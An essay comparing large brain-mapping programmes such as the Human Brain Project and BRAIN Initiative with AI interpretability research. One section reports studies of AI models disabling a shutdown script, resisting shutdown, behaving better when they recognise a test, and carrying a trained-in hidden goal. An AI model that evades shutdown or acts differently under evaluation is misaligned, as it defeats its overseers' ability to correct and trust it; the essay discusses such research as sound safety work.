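Krakauer and colleagues build on David Marr, a vision scientist who separated three levels of explanation. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. Marr thought it much harder to infer the procedure from the machinery than from the problem. Krakauer and colleagues add that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can produce several behaviours. They point out that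 biologists have known the cells and connections of the worm C. elegans for decades but still cannot explain most of its behaviour.

Their best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for a brain to use this difference. Signals from the two ears travel along fibres that delay them by different amounts, and each of a row of detector cells fires only when both signals arrive together. A detector responds when

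*t*(left) + *d*(left) = *t*(right) + *d*(right)

where *t* is the time the sound reaches an ear and *d* is the delay on the way from that ear to the detector. Each detector has its own pair of delays, so the position of the active cell in the row gives the direction of the sound. Decades later, experimenters who knew what to look for found delay lines and detectors of this kind in the owl. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that even extensive recording and anatomy would have led to the same explanation without Jeffress's idea. Gerbils turned out to solve the same problem with a different procedure and a different circuit, so the theory was a guide to what to test and not a guarantee of the answer.

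Their example of weakly electric fish is less one-sided than they suggest. These fish sense objects through distortions in an electric field that they generate, and two fish at the same frequency shift their frequencies apart to avoid jamming each other. Researchers first learned to trigger this response reliably in a tank, and Walter Heiligenberg then traced the circuit behind it from the senses to the muscles. But for years afterwards, experimenters typically applied distortions across the whole fish, which the fish treat as signals from other fish, whereas prey distort only a small patch of the field. After researchers tracked real hunting and imitated it, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that handles the two kinds of signal differently. Careful study of behaviour revealed this filter, but experimenters had missed it earlier because of the behaviour they chose to study, so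 Meinertzhagen's complaint about behavioural experiments applies here.

Krakauer and colleagues also say they would have studied the chip as an engineer would, by first watching how the game's characters move, how the score changes and how the game responds to the joystick, and then asking how the chip produces this behaviour. This would probably work well for a machine built to play one game, but on a general-purpose processor it would mostly reveal how the *Donkey Kong* program works. Jonas and Kording's suggestion of running simple code that isolates a single operation seems more likely to reveal the adder. So a researcher who starts from a question can still choose one that doesn't match how the system's parts are organised.

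### Money and early commitment

In 2014, neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project. Ben-Ari (2017), in *Technology is a useful servant but a dangerous master*, summarises Frégnac's argument that large projects dry up funding for other approaches without guaranteeing a breakthrough. The claim about funding is hard to test because it depends on what governments would otherwise have done with the money.

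A better argument is that a large project has to choose its instruments and procedures early, and hundreds of people then depend on that choice. In the Simons Foundation's *Neuroscience in a Global Era* (2016), Adrienne Fairhall of the University of Washington says that small, flexible groups may be better at working out and testing a new idea. She sees large teams as most useful for developing technology and standardising procedures, which usually come later.

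Zachary Mainen, Michael Häusser and Alexandre Pouget proposed an alternative in *Nature* in 2016, in which laboratories would form their own collaborations around a theory of one brain function, such as how mice forage, with a goal they could reach in about ten years. Theorists and experimenters would design the work together. According to Medical Xpress' *Neuroscientists call for deep collaboration to 'crack' the human brain* (2016), they already had a group of ten theorists and ten experimenters, whose laboratories would run the same experiments on the same equipment and share all the data.

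This plan also commits everyone to one method. In the Simons Foundation article, Matteo Carandini of University College London explains that this can be worthwhile because nobody can pool results from laboratories that use different tasks, species and brain regions. Mainen and his colleagues were also open to large projects. Their model was ATLAS, a particle physics experiment with nearly 3,000 scientists that helped to find the Higgs boson. They wanted a large collaboration to have a precise goal, as ATLAS did, and to grow from its members' interests.

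### The same view in interpretability

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind came to a similar position after trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team announced in a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had given up that goal. It would instead work on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, and judge its methods by whether they solve those problems.

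The team starts from a distant goal, which it calls a North Star. It then picks a proxy task, a problem it can test on current models that should show progress towards the goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task could be to find a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour. A proxy task is good only if success would make the researchers believe they had got closer to the goal.

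They adopted this rule partly because of their own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they judged these by how accurately a given number of features could reproduce a model's activity. The scores improved, but the team could not say how much a smaller error mattered or how small it needed to be. They learned more from trying the features on practical tasks, and the results persuaded them to put less effort into the method. This closely parallels Frégnac's worry about industrialising too early, since many groups had invested in the same tool before anyone knew what it could do.

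The post also recommends trying simple methods first. In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down while it worked through a set of maths problems, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This test could have refuted their hypothesis, and they did not need a map of the model to run it.

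Another example did involve the model's internal activity. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activity associated with recognising a test, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 percent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not provide a better one. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the subtraction might have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but doubts that it did.

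Proxy tasks can also test understanding, much as Jonas and Kording did with the chip. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked researchers to find it. Unlike Jonas and Kording, these researchers did not know the answer beforehand, so they could not check their results against it. The DeepMind team admires the experiment but notes that the researchers also received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of them could succeed with little more than a clever search.

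The team still sees a use for broad catalogues. It found sparse autoencoders good at turning up things nobody was looking for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. But it thinks researchers who already have something specific to study do better to collect examples of it. The team allows exploration without a task but usually aims to find one within about two weeks. Lindsey's team works differently, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that he finds tasks useful as a final check but is wary of relying on them during research.

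### When the tasks stop being a good guide

A method can do well on today's tasks for reasons that won't last. The DeepMind team describes a lie detector that only detects when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of the post, warns that the harder people optimise for a proxy task, the further it drifts from the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that a team that pursues both understanding and a score will end up pursuing the score.

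They answer the lie detector problem by continuing to look for ways a task could mislead them, and replacing any task that does. They also consider the possibility that advanced AI will be quite unlike current language models. They reply that such a difference would undermine almost all experimental safety research, and that much interpretability work already fails to transfer from one kind of model to another. If advanced AI arrives soon, they expect the first dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's.

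This is a fair reply to someone who prefers complete maps, because a feature dictionary for a current model may transfer no better than a lie detector. It is less convincing where a method depends on one property that could change. The Gemini explanation depended on written reasoning, and future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The DeepMind team considers it extremely important to detect deception in such models, but thinks too little is known about them to study the problem productively yet. In such cases it usually advises waiting until suitable models exist, which leaves researchers little time if developers deploy those models quickly. The fix in the Gemini case also did not work on every model, even at the time. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the clearer instructions.

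A reader raised a different worry in a comment on the post, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that curiosity may produce the most important discoveries, and wants some researchers to follow it. But it wants its own work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the chance that very capable AI arrives in two to five years. Someone who expects to have fifty years has much better reason to start with a map.

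## The case that artificial networks are easier to map than brains

Mapping a language model need not take fifty years, because most of what slowed the brain mappers was the difficulty of getting data out of tissue, which models don't present. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah listed six advantages he has over neuroscientists and urged his colleagues to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible". Most of his examples came from networks that process images, so the list needs checking against language models.

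### Recording every neuron and knowing every weight

Unlike a neuroscientist, Olah could record every neuron in a network as it processed millions of images. The recordings had no noise, and he could return to the same unchanged neurons for more. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) says this access far exceeds what researchers have even with the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers can also intervene while a network is still training, which is a little like altering an animal's development.

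All this is also true of language models, for anyone who has the weights. The remaining limit is the choice of inputs. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that the text collections that researchers search for a feature's strongest examples are typically smaller than the model's training data. A search for a rare feature may turn up very few examples.

The next advantage Olah listed was that researchers have a network's weights, whereas even a complete connectome would not give the strength of each connection. In image networks, where the weight between two neurons is the same for every picture, he and his colleagues could sometimes read an algorithm directly from the weights. This is harder in a language model. Its weights are just as exact, but its attention patterns change with the text, so one neuron can strongly influence another in one sentence and not at all in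 the next. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by covering one prompt at a time.

### Repeated weights

Olah thought people underrated how much repetition helps. The image networks he studied apply the same weights across the whole picture, so anyone who understands an edge detector in the top left corner also understands its copies everywhere else. In early vision, this often cuts the number of unique neurons by a factor of 10,000 or more. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons. The equivalent layers of the image model InceptionV1, generously defined, have about 1,000 unique neurons, few enough for a small team to study one at a time.

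Of the six advantages, weight repetition applied most clearly to image networks. Language models also repeat weights, because they apply the same ones at every position in a text. But far more is left to study after accounting for that repetition, and no team can study Claude 3 Sonnet's 30 million known features by hand. Olah also noted in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) that people designed the repeating structure of image networks, while transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learn more of their structure during training.

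### Inputs built to excite a neuron

A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear, fur, or something else that often appears in the same photographs. Olah's solution was feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the neuron respond more strongly. Whatever appears in the final picture is there because it excited the neuron, so if the picture shows only an eye, the neuron probably detects eyes. Neuroscientists have tried the same method using an artificial network as a model of the brain, but the picture may then contain things that excite the model but not the brain.

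The method was hard to apply to text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) reported in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that this had kept anyone from making it work on language models. Their program estimates which word swaps would activate the target most, tries them, keeps the best and repeats, while favouring prompts that read like normal text.

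Searches like this often get stuck on a mediocre prompt. Cardoso and colleagues reduced the problem by growing several prompts separately before refining them. For features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they found stronger prompts than earlier methods did. Each run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, which is fast enough for a feature that a researcher already wants to study. Covering 30 million features would take one processor about 76 years, and longer on a bigger model, so large catalogues still depend on searching text for examples.

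### Exact interventions on a shared network

Neuroscientists can genetically alter chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. In an artificial network, researchers can edit any part, down to a single weight. Olah's examples include removing trees from generated images by deleting a few neurons, and making a game-playing program unable to detect one kind of enemy without harming its other skills. Researchers can edit language models just as exactly, though the effects can be hard to interpret.

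His last advantage was that everyone can study the same network. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron loses it when the probe comes out or the animal dies. Olah and his collaborators all knew unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 as a car detector, and they had thousands of such "footholds" from which to explore the rest. This works equally well for a language model whose developer publishes the weights. (He added a bonus, which is that no animals suffer.)

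### Olah's argument to neuroscientists

In March 2026 Olah gave a keynote at COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. He asked the organisers not to post the talk online, but one attendee described it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if people can't understand language models, they probably can't understand brains either. He asked the audience to help, and told them they had "two to three years" to make a difference to AI's impact.

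The argument depends on models being easier to map in every way that matters. If brains have some helpful structure that models lack, researchers could fail with models and still succeed with brains. The argument also gives no reason to expect success with either. At most, it gives neuroscientists a reason to follow the results from work on models.

The attendee accepted the technical points but thought Olah had misjudged his audience. Ten years ago, people who wanted to study intelligence in general and people who wanted to understand brains could both work in neuroscience. Many in the first group have since moved to AI, and those who stayed tend to care about animals and brains for their own sake. An openly hostile question drew applause, and people posted memes in the conference chat. The reaction is weak evidence about whether Olah was right, because the audience may have been responding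 to his tone. He had opened with a list of his fears about AI and ended by expressing kinship with Enrico Fermi, the physicist who fled fascist Italy.

### What complete access leaves undone

Complete access lets researchers measure everything in a network, but they still have to work out what the measurements mean. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this as a reversal of normal science. Physicists observe the world and look for mathematics to describe it, whereas interpretability researchers already have a network's full mathematics and have to run experiments to understand it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares their data to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and notes that nobody can use the data to predict how a model will respond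 to new prompts. Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their microprocessor.

Exact interventions can also give misleading results. According to Quanta Magazine, even when researchers have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, they can sometimes change the model's knowledge of that concept by editing a different place. Some models contain many separate groups of components that do the same job. In others, when researchers switch off one part, other parts take over its work.

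Brains compensate too, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. When experimenters suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song falters, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song soon recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so it exaggerates how much the song depends on that region. In both birds and models, the effect of removing a part depends partly on how the rest of the system responds.

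If parts can stand in for one another, removing them one at a time isn't enough, and researchers may need to test combinations. A set of *n* parts has 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 parts. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites a proof that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Fast, easy experiments don't help much when the number required grows exponentially.

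But the worst case may be rare, and a good hypothesis can make most of the tests unnecessary. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a brain region that mice use to plan movements, which has a left and a right half. The plan might depend on one half alone, on two independent copies, or on the halves supporting each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the mouse had to move. These two kinds of test showed that each half can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

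Exact access helps most when researchers have a specific hypothesis to test. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes a puzzling result in which the internal activity of language models trained only on text could predict activity in parts of the human brain that process the sounds of speech. Toneva's group suspected that the models were tracking the number of letters in each word, which correlates with the number of sounds. When they removed information about word length from a model, the prediction failed. Toneva says they noticed the problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well.

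*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls interpretability "artificial neuroscience" and cites its fast, exact experiments as an advantage. But it predicts that fully interpreting artificial networks will take about as much effort as interpreting biological ones.

### What brains offer that models lack

The visual cortex is at the back of the head in nearly everyone, and most of the cell types in one fly recur in the next, so a discovery about one brain helps researchers understand others. Functions in artificial networks have no such standard location, and if developers train the same network again from a different random start, a function may end up in different neurons. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which proposes borrowing methods from neuroscience, warns that functions may be harder to localise in artificial networks than in brains.

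Evolution also gives biologists a clue to what a circuit is for. An owl that hunts in the dark needs to locate sounds, so it makes sense to look for a circuit that locates them. Developers know that a language model is initially trained to predict the next word, but that objective applies to the whole model and gives little hint about what any one part does.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) argues that the simpler part of neuroscience is learning how nature sets up a brain, through its anatomy, cell types and learning rules. People already know the equivalent rules for an artificial network because they wrote them. They don't know what training has put into the weights, which according to the paper would probably be extremely hard to understand, in both models and brains. If this is right, neuroscientists still have some manageable discoveries ahead, while interpretability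 researchers start with the hardest part. Olah's COSYNE argument then looks weaker, because people could learn a great deal about brains without understanding a language model.

Models do have some stable structure, though. Olah found the same type of detector, for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in every vision network he studied. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant across training and model size even as its components change. Models may therefore have a stable set of algorithms, which would be harder to see than a stable set of parts.

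In *Interpreting biological vs. artificial neural networks*, the fly researcher Yin describes an advantage of artificial networks that is missing from Olah's list. People know what an artificial network's inputs and outputs mean because they designed both for their own use, but nobody has a fly's senses. Neuroscientists therefore tend to know most about the neurons closest to the sense organs and muscles. Yin suggests describing unfamiliar neurons by how they relate to known ones, and is compiling a list of known neurons for this purpose. Researchers in both fields work outwards from the few units they understand, as Olah did in InceptionV1.

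### Who can study the same model

Researchers can build directly on findings about a network only if they can study that network themselves. InceptionV1 was open to everyone, but most outside researchers can use the leading companies' models only through an interface that returns text and hides the activations. They study smaller open models instead and hope that the findings carry over. Developers also replace their models within months, while neuroscientists will still be able to study fruit flies in fifty years.

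Most of the obstacles to measuring a brain disappear in a language model, but most of the obstacles to interpreting one remain.

| Obstacle for brain projects | Does it apply to a language model? |
|---|---|
| Cutting, imaging and tracing tissue, as in the MICrONS block | Not at all. The developer has the wiring from the start. |
| Proofreading, which took 33 person-years for the female fly brain | Not at all. The weights contain no tracing errors. |
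| Unknown synaptic strengths and neuromodulators | Not at all. Every weight is known, and nothing acts outside the network. |
| Noisy recordings from a sample of neurons | Not at all, for anyone with the weights. |
| Unfamiliar senses and behaviour, as in flies | Not at all for text, which people can read. |
| Differences between individuals | Partly. Copies are identical, but separately trained models differ. |
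| Only a few centres can produce the data | Partly. Anyone can study an open model, but the leading companies keep their weights private. |
| Too many parts to study one at a time | Partly. Repeated weights help, but millions of features remain. |
| No agreed unit, as with cell types | Fully. Researchers disagree about neurons and features. |
| Other parts compensate for a damaged one, as in songbirds | Fully. Models can repair themselves in the same way. |
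| Good data without an explanation, as with the worm | Fully. Exact data have not made models predictable. |

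## How the Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative turned out

Amodei's 2027 deadline for detecting most model problems and Ho's 2028 prediction of fully decoded networks both attach dates to very large goals. In 2009, a prominent neuroscientist similarly said that a simulated human brain was ten years away. This idea grew into the Human Brain Project (HBP), which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023. The United States also launched its BRAIN Initiative in 2013, but its planners mostly promised better tools.

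### The promise

Henry Markram, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, made the claim at a TED conference in Oxford. He was then running Blue Brain, a project that had been working since 2005 to simulate small pieces of rat brain. He argued that neuroscientists had published more findings than anyone could fit together, and that building a simulation would force them to combine the findings and would show which measurements were missing. Researchers could use the finished simulation to study brain diseases.

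This is a reasonable case for building simulations, but it gives no reason to expect a simulation of a whole human brain within ten years. In 2009, nobody knew how many measurements were missing or how much detail a simulation needed.

The EU chose the HBP as one of two research "flagships" in 2013, with a headline budget of €1 billion. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, reprinted from a 2023 *Nature* news report, Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge doubts that the project would have won the money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the competition rewarded applicants for promising more than they could deliver.

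The written proposal was more careful than the talk. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the proposal's aim to build a shared computing infrastructure for brain research "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Defenders and critics later judged the project by different parts of that aim.

### A simulated piece of rat cortex

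The best evidence of what Markram's method could do came from Blue Brain, which had separate Swiss funding. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of about 0.3 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

The team had not traced this wiring from a real block of tissue, as the MICrONS team later did in a mouse. They had recordings and detailed shapes for a sample of neurons, and rules for working out the rest:

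1. Cells. They sorted neurons into 55 types by shape, then filled the block with slightly varied copies of the sampled cells, in the proportions that anatomists had measured for each layer of cortex.
2. Connections. With 55 types there are 3,025 possible pairings of a sending type and a receiving type, and experimenters had measured only a small fraction of them. A program therefore found every place where an axon passed close enough to another cell to form a synapse. This gave far more contacts than real tissue has, so the program removed contacts until the totals agreed with the available measurements, such as the number of synapses a connected pair usually shares.
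3. Strengths. Where nobody had measured how strongly one type drives another, the team used values from similar pairings.

The second step assumes that geometry largely determines wiring. If wiring also depends on what neurons respond to, the simulation will have roughly the right number of connections, but some will join the wrong cells.

To validate the model, the team compared it with measurements they had not used to build it. They then simulated experiments that other laboratories had done on living animals. As in real cortex, the simulated neurons tended to fire in a similar order during bursts of spontaneous activity, and some fired in step with the overall activity of the population while others did not. These are good tests because the team did not adjust the model to fit each experiment, but a few matches leave most of the guessed connections unchecked.

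The model mainly explained the effect of calcium in the fluid around the cells. At the high levels that experimenters often use for brain slices, the simulated neurons fired together in waves. At lower levels, closer to those in a living animal, synapses released their chemicals less reliably and the neurons fired more independently. Near the boundary between these two states, small changes could switch the network from one to the other. The calcium effect may help explain why slices behave differently from living brains.

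The explanation may not have needed so much detail. Theorists had already found switches between synchronised and independent firing in much simpler networks with only two types of neuron, excitatory and inhibitory. The detailed model can link the switch to a quantity that an experimenter controls, which is a real but modest gain for ten years' work.

The model also left out learning, neuromodulators and non-neuronal cells, and it had no body or behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many as the simulated block. Faster computers would help simulate more neurons, but they would not supply the missing measurements.

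### The open letter and the mediation

By the time the rat simulation appeared, Markram had lost control of the HBP. According to Scientific American, he and the other two members of its executive committee cut much of its cognitive neuroscience research in 2014, and 18 laboratories left the project. Markram says there was a dispute over how to divide the money.

That July, opponents published an open letter to the European Commission. They complained that the project's approach was too narrow, that the cut had narrowed it further, and that the project's managers were not open or independent enough. They asked for an independent review of the science and management, and for an external steering committee. If the Commission refused, they said, they would not apply for the grants meant to bring outside laboratories into the project. As an alternative, they suggested spending the money on neuroscience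 more broadly. Scientific American reports more than 150 signatories and Pipa and colleagues report several hundred, probably because the list kept growing after publication.

The people who reviewed the dispute mostly sided with the critics, although some signatories stood to gain if the money went elsewhere. Markram explains the dispute by saying that parts of the field "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

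In September 2014 the HBP's board started a formal mediation. Scientific American describes the mediators as independent specialists, though Pipa and colleagues report that the 27 members of the committee came from both inside and outside the project. Their report came out in March 2015, and they told the HBP to:

- set concrete long-term objectives that it could achieve in the time available
- concentrate on fewer activities
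- develop several models that complement one another and cover different scales
- bring cognitive and systems neuroscience back
- spend part of the budget on open calls for research from outside the project
- explain its mission clearly and faithfully.

The first of these recommendations implies that the project's goal was poorly chosen, and the last implies that the public had been misled about that goal, intentionally or not.

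The board had already voted in February 2015 to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body. Pipa and colleagues report that the HBP accepted all the recommendations. They attribute the lasting division in the field to "initial perturbations, miscommunications, or misunderstandings", which understates complaints that led the project to change its leaders and its scientific plan.

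### From a brain to an infrastructure

After 2015 the HBP put much more effort into the first half of its original aim. In 2016 it opened six computing platforms for work such as brain simulation, data analysis and robotics. Katrin Amunts, its scientific research director, told *Nature* that the platforms were "rather independent" at first. In its last three years the project combined them into EBRAINS, an online service where researchers can find brain data and run simulations.

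The most complete scientific product is probably the Multilevel Human Brain Atlas. Researchers cut post-mortem brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, and marked the borders between regions where the arrangement of cells changed. Because they did this for several brains, the atlas gives the probability that a given point belongs to a given region. It has more than 200 of these probability maps, including some of prefrontal regions that anatomists had not previously identified. The atlas shows regions rather than the wiring between individual cells, and a connectome of the same brain would be a far larger undertaking.

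Another team used microscope images to build a model of CA1, a part of the hippocampus that matters for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. It is much larger than Blue Brain's model of rat cortex. As with the rat model, though, a program generated the individual connections, and the model's size is little indication of how accurate they are.

The project's most advanced medical work used far less detail. Surgeons can treat some people with epilepsy by removing the tissue where seizures begin, but the operation often fails if they misjudge where that is. Viktor Jirsa of Aix-Marseille University and his colleagues fit a model to scans of a patient's brain, simulate how seizures would spread, and estimate where they start. Each part of the model represents the average activity of a large population of neurons, so the researchers don't need to know how individual cells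 connect. A clinical trial called EPINOV recruited 356 people in 11 French hospitals to test whether this improves surgery. Pipa and colleagues were still waiting for the results when they finished their assessment in July 2024.

If the trial succeeds, it will be good evidence that brain simulation can be useful, but it will give little support to simulating every cell. Jirsa's team started from a practical problem and chose a level of detail to suit it, which is closer to the approach the question-first critics recommend. Jirsa says he could not have done the work without EBRAINS, so shared infrastructure can still help people who start from a question.

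### Two verdicts on the same project

The European Commission commissioned the *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* and published it in September 2024. Five outside experts wrote it, with a note that the views are theirs alone. However, many of the figures come from the project's own documents, and the head of the Commission department that oversaw the project wrote a foreword praising its "paradigm shift in brain research". The summary on the assessment's web page repeats the praise but doesn't mention the dispute.

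Pipa and colleagues treat building an infrastructure as the Human Brain Project's specific objective, and the project did well by that standard. By the end, its infrastructure, EBRAINS, held more than 1,000 datasets and had about 8,500 returning users from nearly 1,500 institutions. The project had also produced more than 3,000 publications and 12 new companies. It exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly the targets for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS.

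Neuroscientists elsewhere have praised the service, and these figures show that people used it, but not what researchers discovered with it or whether a cheaper service would have done as well. The Commission seems to have had doubts too. In March 2023 it turned down a €38 million application to keep EBRAINS running. It reopened the call in June and started a grant of that size in January 2024 to fund development until 2026.

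Miryam Naddaf, a reporter for *Nature*, judged the project on the other half of its aim and concluded that it did not simulate the whole human brain. Pipa and colleagues don't dispute this. They write that the brain is "still not fully understood", that linking microscopic detail to behaviour is at an early stage, and that cell-level simulations are too expensive for most researchers. Read without their summary, these passages could leave a reader with much the same view as Naddaf's.

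Her sources include people who worked on the project and people who left it. Yves Frégnac, the critic of industrialised neuroscience, was a member and told her, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theorist at the University of Göttingen who left after signing the open letter, expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years' work and saw none. David Hansel, who was never a member, said the project had no list of reasonable questions to answer. Even Jirsa, who sat on its board, said in 2023 that its robotics research had "zero link" to its clinical research.

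Wolf's standard may be too high, since most research programmes don't produce a conceptual breakthrough in ten years. Hansel's complaint is harder to answer, because the mediators had made nearly the same complaint in 2015.

Sources disagree about how much of the Human Brain Project's funding came from the EU. Pipa and colleagues describe €607 million as EU funding, while Scientific American gives the same total but attributes only €406 million of it to the EU. Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project* also puts spending at around €600 million, so by all three accounts the project received much less than its headline €1 billion. A larger budget would have paid for more data and computing, but it probably wouldn't have produced a simulated brain, because the project would still have lacked most of the measurements it needed.

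### A programme built around tools

The BRAIN Initiative also began with a single large goal. In 2012 a group of scientists proposed the Brain Activity Map, which would record every spike from every neuron in a circuit, and eventually in much larger parts of the brain. President Obama announced a broader programme in April 2013, with about $100 million planned for its first year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then asked a working group of neuroscientists how to spend its share.

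The group's report, *BRAIN 2025*, came out in June 2014. It replaced the single target with seven priorities, including a census of cell types, maps of circuits at several scales, better ways to record and control neurons, and theory to make sense of the results. The group recommended spending about $4.5 billion over 12 years, with the first half of the programme focused on developing tools and the second on using them to make discoveries.

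Ten NIH institutes run the programme together, and no single laboratory or leader controls the work. Scientists respond to published calls, reviewers from the field score their applications, and the institutes choose among the best according to their priorities. If one method for recording neurons fails, a competing laboratory may have a better one. But nobody is responsible for making the results fit together.

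The main products include a census of cell types across the mouse brain and support for the FlyWire map of a fly brain. The wider initiative, which includes other government agencies, also paid for MICrONS. Other grants went to electrodes, microscopes, genetic tools for reaching particular cells, and implants for patients. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) describes a pilot study in which Nanthia Suthana's team looked for patterns of activity linked to fear and traumatic memories in people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, then programmed implants to detect these patterns and respond with electrical stimulation. The pilot was too small to show how well the treatment works. Montojo has supported the initiative through private foundations for more than a decade, so her account is sympathetic.

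It is hard to say how much of this happened because of the BRAIN Initiative. Many of the laboratories also had other funding, and some would have developed similar tools anyway. The same difficulty applies to the HBP's 3,000 papers.

The BRAIN Initiative later adopted some definite targets. In 2019 a second advisory group suggested several large projects, including a map of the wiring of a whole mouse brain. Several groups had already mapped smaller pieces of brain, so the advisers had a much better idea of what the work would involve than Markram had in 2009. NIH now funds a programme called BRAIN CONNECTS to develop methods for making the mouse brain map.

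### The budget since 2022

Congress funds the initiative through a base budget that it gives the ten institutes each year and through the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set extra amounts in advance for fiscal years 2017 to 2026. (A US fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.) NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives the figures up to 2025. The 2026 figures come from The Transmitter's report on a bill that Congress later passed (Society for Neuroscience, *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill*, 2026).

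| Fiscal year | Base budget ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |
| 2027 | Undecided | 0 | Undecided |

The sharp fall in 2024 resulted from how Congress put together the record 2023 budget. When Cures Act money rose by $298 million that year, Congress cut the base by $238 million. In 2024 the Cures Act money fell as scheduled, but Congress did not restore the base. If the base had stayed at $468 million, the 2024 budget would have been $640 million instead of $402 million.

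Funding for 2025 followed the same pattern. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that Congress mostly held NIH funding at its previous level but let the Cures Act money for precision medicine and brain research fall by $280 million, including $81 million for the BRAIN Initiative. The cuts are therefore very weak evidence of how well the programme was working, since Congress had set most of the amounts years earlier.

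The 2026 increase may fund less research than it appears to, because NIH has begun to pay for some multi-year grants entirely in advance. Each laboratory still gets the same total, but its grant takes more of a single year's budget, so fewer laboratories can get one.

The Cures Act money has run out, which leaves a gap of $195 million for fiscal year 2027. In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million, equal to the programme's 2022 base, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. If Congress again provides only the 2026 base of $234 million, the programme will have about a third of its 2023 budget.

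The first bills would increase NIH's total budget. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that a House committee rejected the President's request for a cut of over 10 percent and proposed a 0.2 percent rise instead. A summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats confirms that the bill contains no Cures Act money. The bill does give an extra $62 million to the neurological institute, one of the ten that run the BRAIN Initiative. Even spending all of this on the initiative would replace less than a third of the funding it has lost.

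The Senate proposed $500 million more for NIH in November, as AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026) noted. The two chambers had still not agreed at the start of December. Temporary funding was keeping the government open until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

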